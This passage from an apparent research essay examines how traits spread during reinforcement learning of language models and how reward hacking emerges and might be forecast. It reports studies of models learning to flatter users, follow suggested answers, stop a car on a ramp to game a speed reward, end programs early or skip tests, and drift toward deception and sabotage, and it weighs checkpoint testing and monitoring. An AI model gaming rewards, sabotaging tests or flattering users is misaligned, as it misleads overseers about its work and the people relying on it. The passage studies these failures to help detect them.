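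Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and one update raises this to 12%. Flattering answers then have ω = 1.2 on average, and the others have about 0.98. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.02, which equals the full increase from 10% to 12%. Flattery can spread this way even if the reward doesn't score it, as long as flattering answers tended to be the ones that training reinforced. The researchers call a trait that spreads like this a hitchhiker.

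They tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion weights, over 100 training updates on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the model earned a reward only for answering correctly. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every suggestion in a test where all the suggestions were wrong. This makes sense, since following a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. The sum of the covariances closely tracked the measured rise in suggestion-following.

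But finding ω requires the model from after each update, so the calculation explains a change that has already happened. To forecast a change, a researcher would have to estimate ω before the update, perhaps from the advantage that GRPO gives each answer, and then check the estimate against the next checkpoint. Even a good estimate would cover only one step. After many steps, the model writes different answers, and a trait that was once associated with high reward may no longer be.

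The same caution applies to any decomposition of this kind, including TSD. Measuring today's pressures accurately is an advance over arguing about them, and a developer could use the measurements to identify which traits are likely to grow next. The developer could predict when those traits will grow only if the pressures stay the same or change in a known way. The traits must also appear in the sampled answers. Soubki and colleagues note that selection cannot act on a trait that none of the answers show, and a sample of 1,000 answers will usually miss a trait that appears in one answer out of 10,000.

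### When reward hacking begins

Wrong forecasts do the most harm when they miss reward hacking, because the curve that developers watch keeps rising. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave an early demonstration in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built tasks with two rewards, one to train the agent and one to represent what the designers wanted, then varied the agents' network size, training time and other sources of capability.

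In one task, the agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The measured reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the intended reward was a short average journey time. Agents with smaller networks merged into the traffic, but those above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp. This let the many cars already on the highway go faster, which raised the measured reward, but the stopped car never arrived, so the intended reward fell sharply. The abrupt change came with network size rather than training time, so it is evidence that reward hacking can have a threshold, but only indirect evidence about when a single training run will cross one.

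Later work tracked when such behaviour began during training. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) describes a model that learned two tricks that worked on many of its programming tasks. It ended the program before the tests could fail, or skipped the tests altogether. Researchers noticed the tricks because a second model was monitoring the first model's written reasoning.

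In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a model on documents describing reward hacks, then on programming tasks where those hacks worked. When the model learned to hack, its scores on tests of deception and sabotage got worse at the same point in training, although nobody had trained it to do either. The onset of hacking was a useful marker for these other changes. The point in training at which hacking began is less informative, because the documents had already made the hacks familiar to the model. By the formula for a single decision, raising the starting rate of a successful hack from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 would shorten the plateau about a hundredfold.

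Researchers have begun trying to forecast reward hacking. In a 2026 study reported by Barez and colleagues, Abahana and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of language models trained on human preferences. They predicted future reward hacking from diagnostics such as the reward model's uncertainty, the variety of the outputs and how far the policy had moved. The predictor had an ROC-AUC of 0.82, meaning that 82% of the time it gave a higher risk score to a case that led to hacking than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

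Unlike most of the other signs, this one predicts what comes next, but it would still raise many false alarms. Suppose 5% of intervals between checkpoints lead to hacking, and the risk scores for those intervals and for the harmless ones form two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 80% of the real cases would also flag about a third of the harmless ones, so only about one alarm in nine would be genuine. That may be accurate enough to decide where to look more closely, but not to justify stopping a run.

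It is harder to predict when a model will begin to aim at the reward itself, instead of learning separate tricks that happen to earn it. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, uses a mathematical toy model to predict that more varied training makes such reward-seeking more likely, because reasoning about what the grader rewards could help in every kind of task, while a trick helps in only one. When the model's initial probability of reward-seeking is plotted against the variety of training on logarithmic axes, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line. Each tenfold fall in that probability can therefore be offset by multiplying the variety of training by roughly the same factor. The prediction is clear and was made before the relevant experiments, but so far it applies only to the toy model.

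Evidence from actual models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, developed at Apollo and OpenAI, that can be applied at different points in a training run. The test uses invented documents to teach checkpoints that the grader likes one thing and another authority, such as the user, likes something else, then measures which of them the model tries to please. In December, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the test to OLMo-3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find that the training made the model a reward seeker. The two projects used different models and training, so the negative result does not refute the first, but it does mean that developers can't assume reward-seeking will appear after a given amount of reinforcement learning.

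### What tests of intermediate checkpoints can assure

Barez and colleagues argue that because a capability can appear after a small amount of extra training, testing intermediate checkpoints gives only limited assurance about the final model's safety. In the run shown in the earlier table, the agent succeeds 1% of the time at step 900, and a test of 100 attempts has a 38% chance of recording no successes. By step 1,050, it succeeds 97% of the time. A developer who tested at step 900 would have learned almost nothing relevant about a model released from step 1,050.

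The argument holds for a test that only checks whether the agent can do something today, but better tests weaken it considerably. With 3,000 attempts instead of 100, a developer would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at step 0, when the rate is still one in 1,000. Testing every ten steps would detect the rise while it is happening. A developer can also fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on the dangerous task, as in the work on emergence laws, to find out how close it is to acquiring the ability. These measures take more resources, and someone must have thought of the right behaviour to test, but they let the developer estimate how far the agent is from the ability instead of only recording a pass or a fail.

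The strength of this argument also depends on how often real capabilities jump. Some reported jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and many skills improve gradually enough that each checkpoint resembles the one before. But nobody can yet predict which skills will jump, so a developer can't assume that the dangerous ones will improve gradually.

Developers can still learn just as much about the final model by testing it. The argument matters most when they keep training after their last thorough test, or when they let a model act on real systems during training, where it could cause harm before the next test. In the first case, they can test again after the last update, which is simple but slow. In the second, they have to monitor the model during training. Barez and colleagues propose that developers set limits for their measurements in advance, intervene or return to an earlier checkpoint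 when a measurement crosses its limit, and then test whether the problem comes back as training continues. Researchers have demonstrated the separate steps, but no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.
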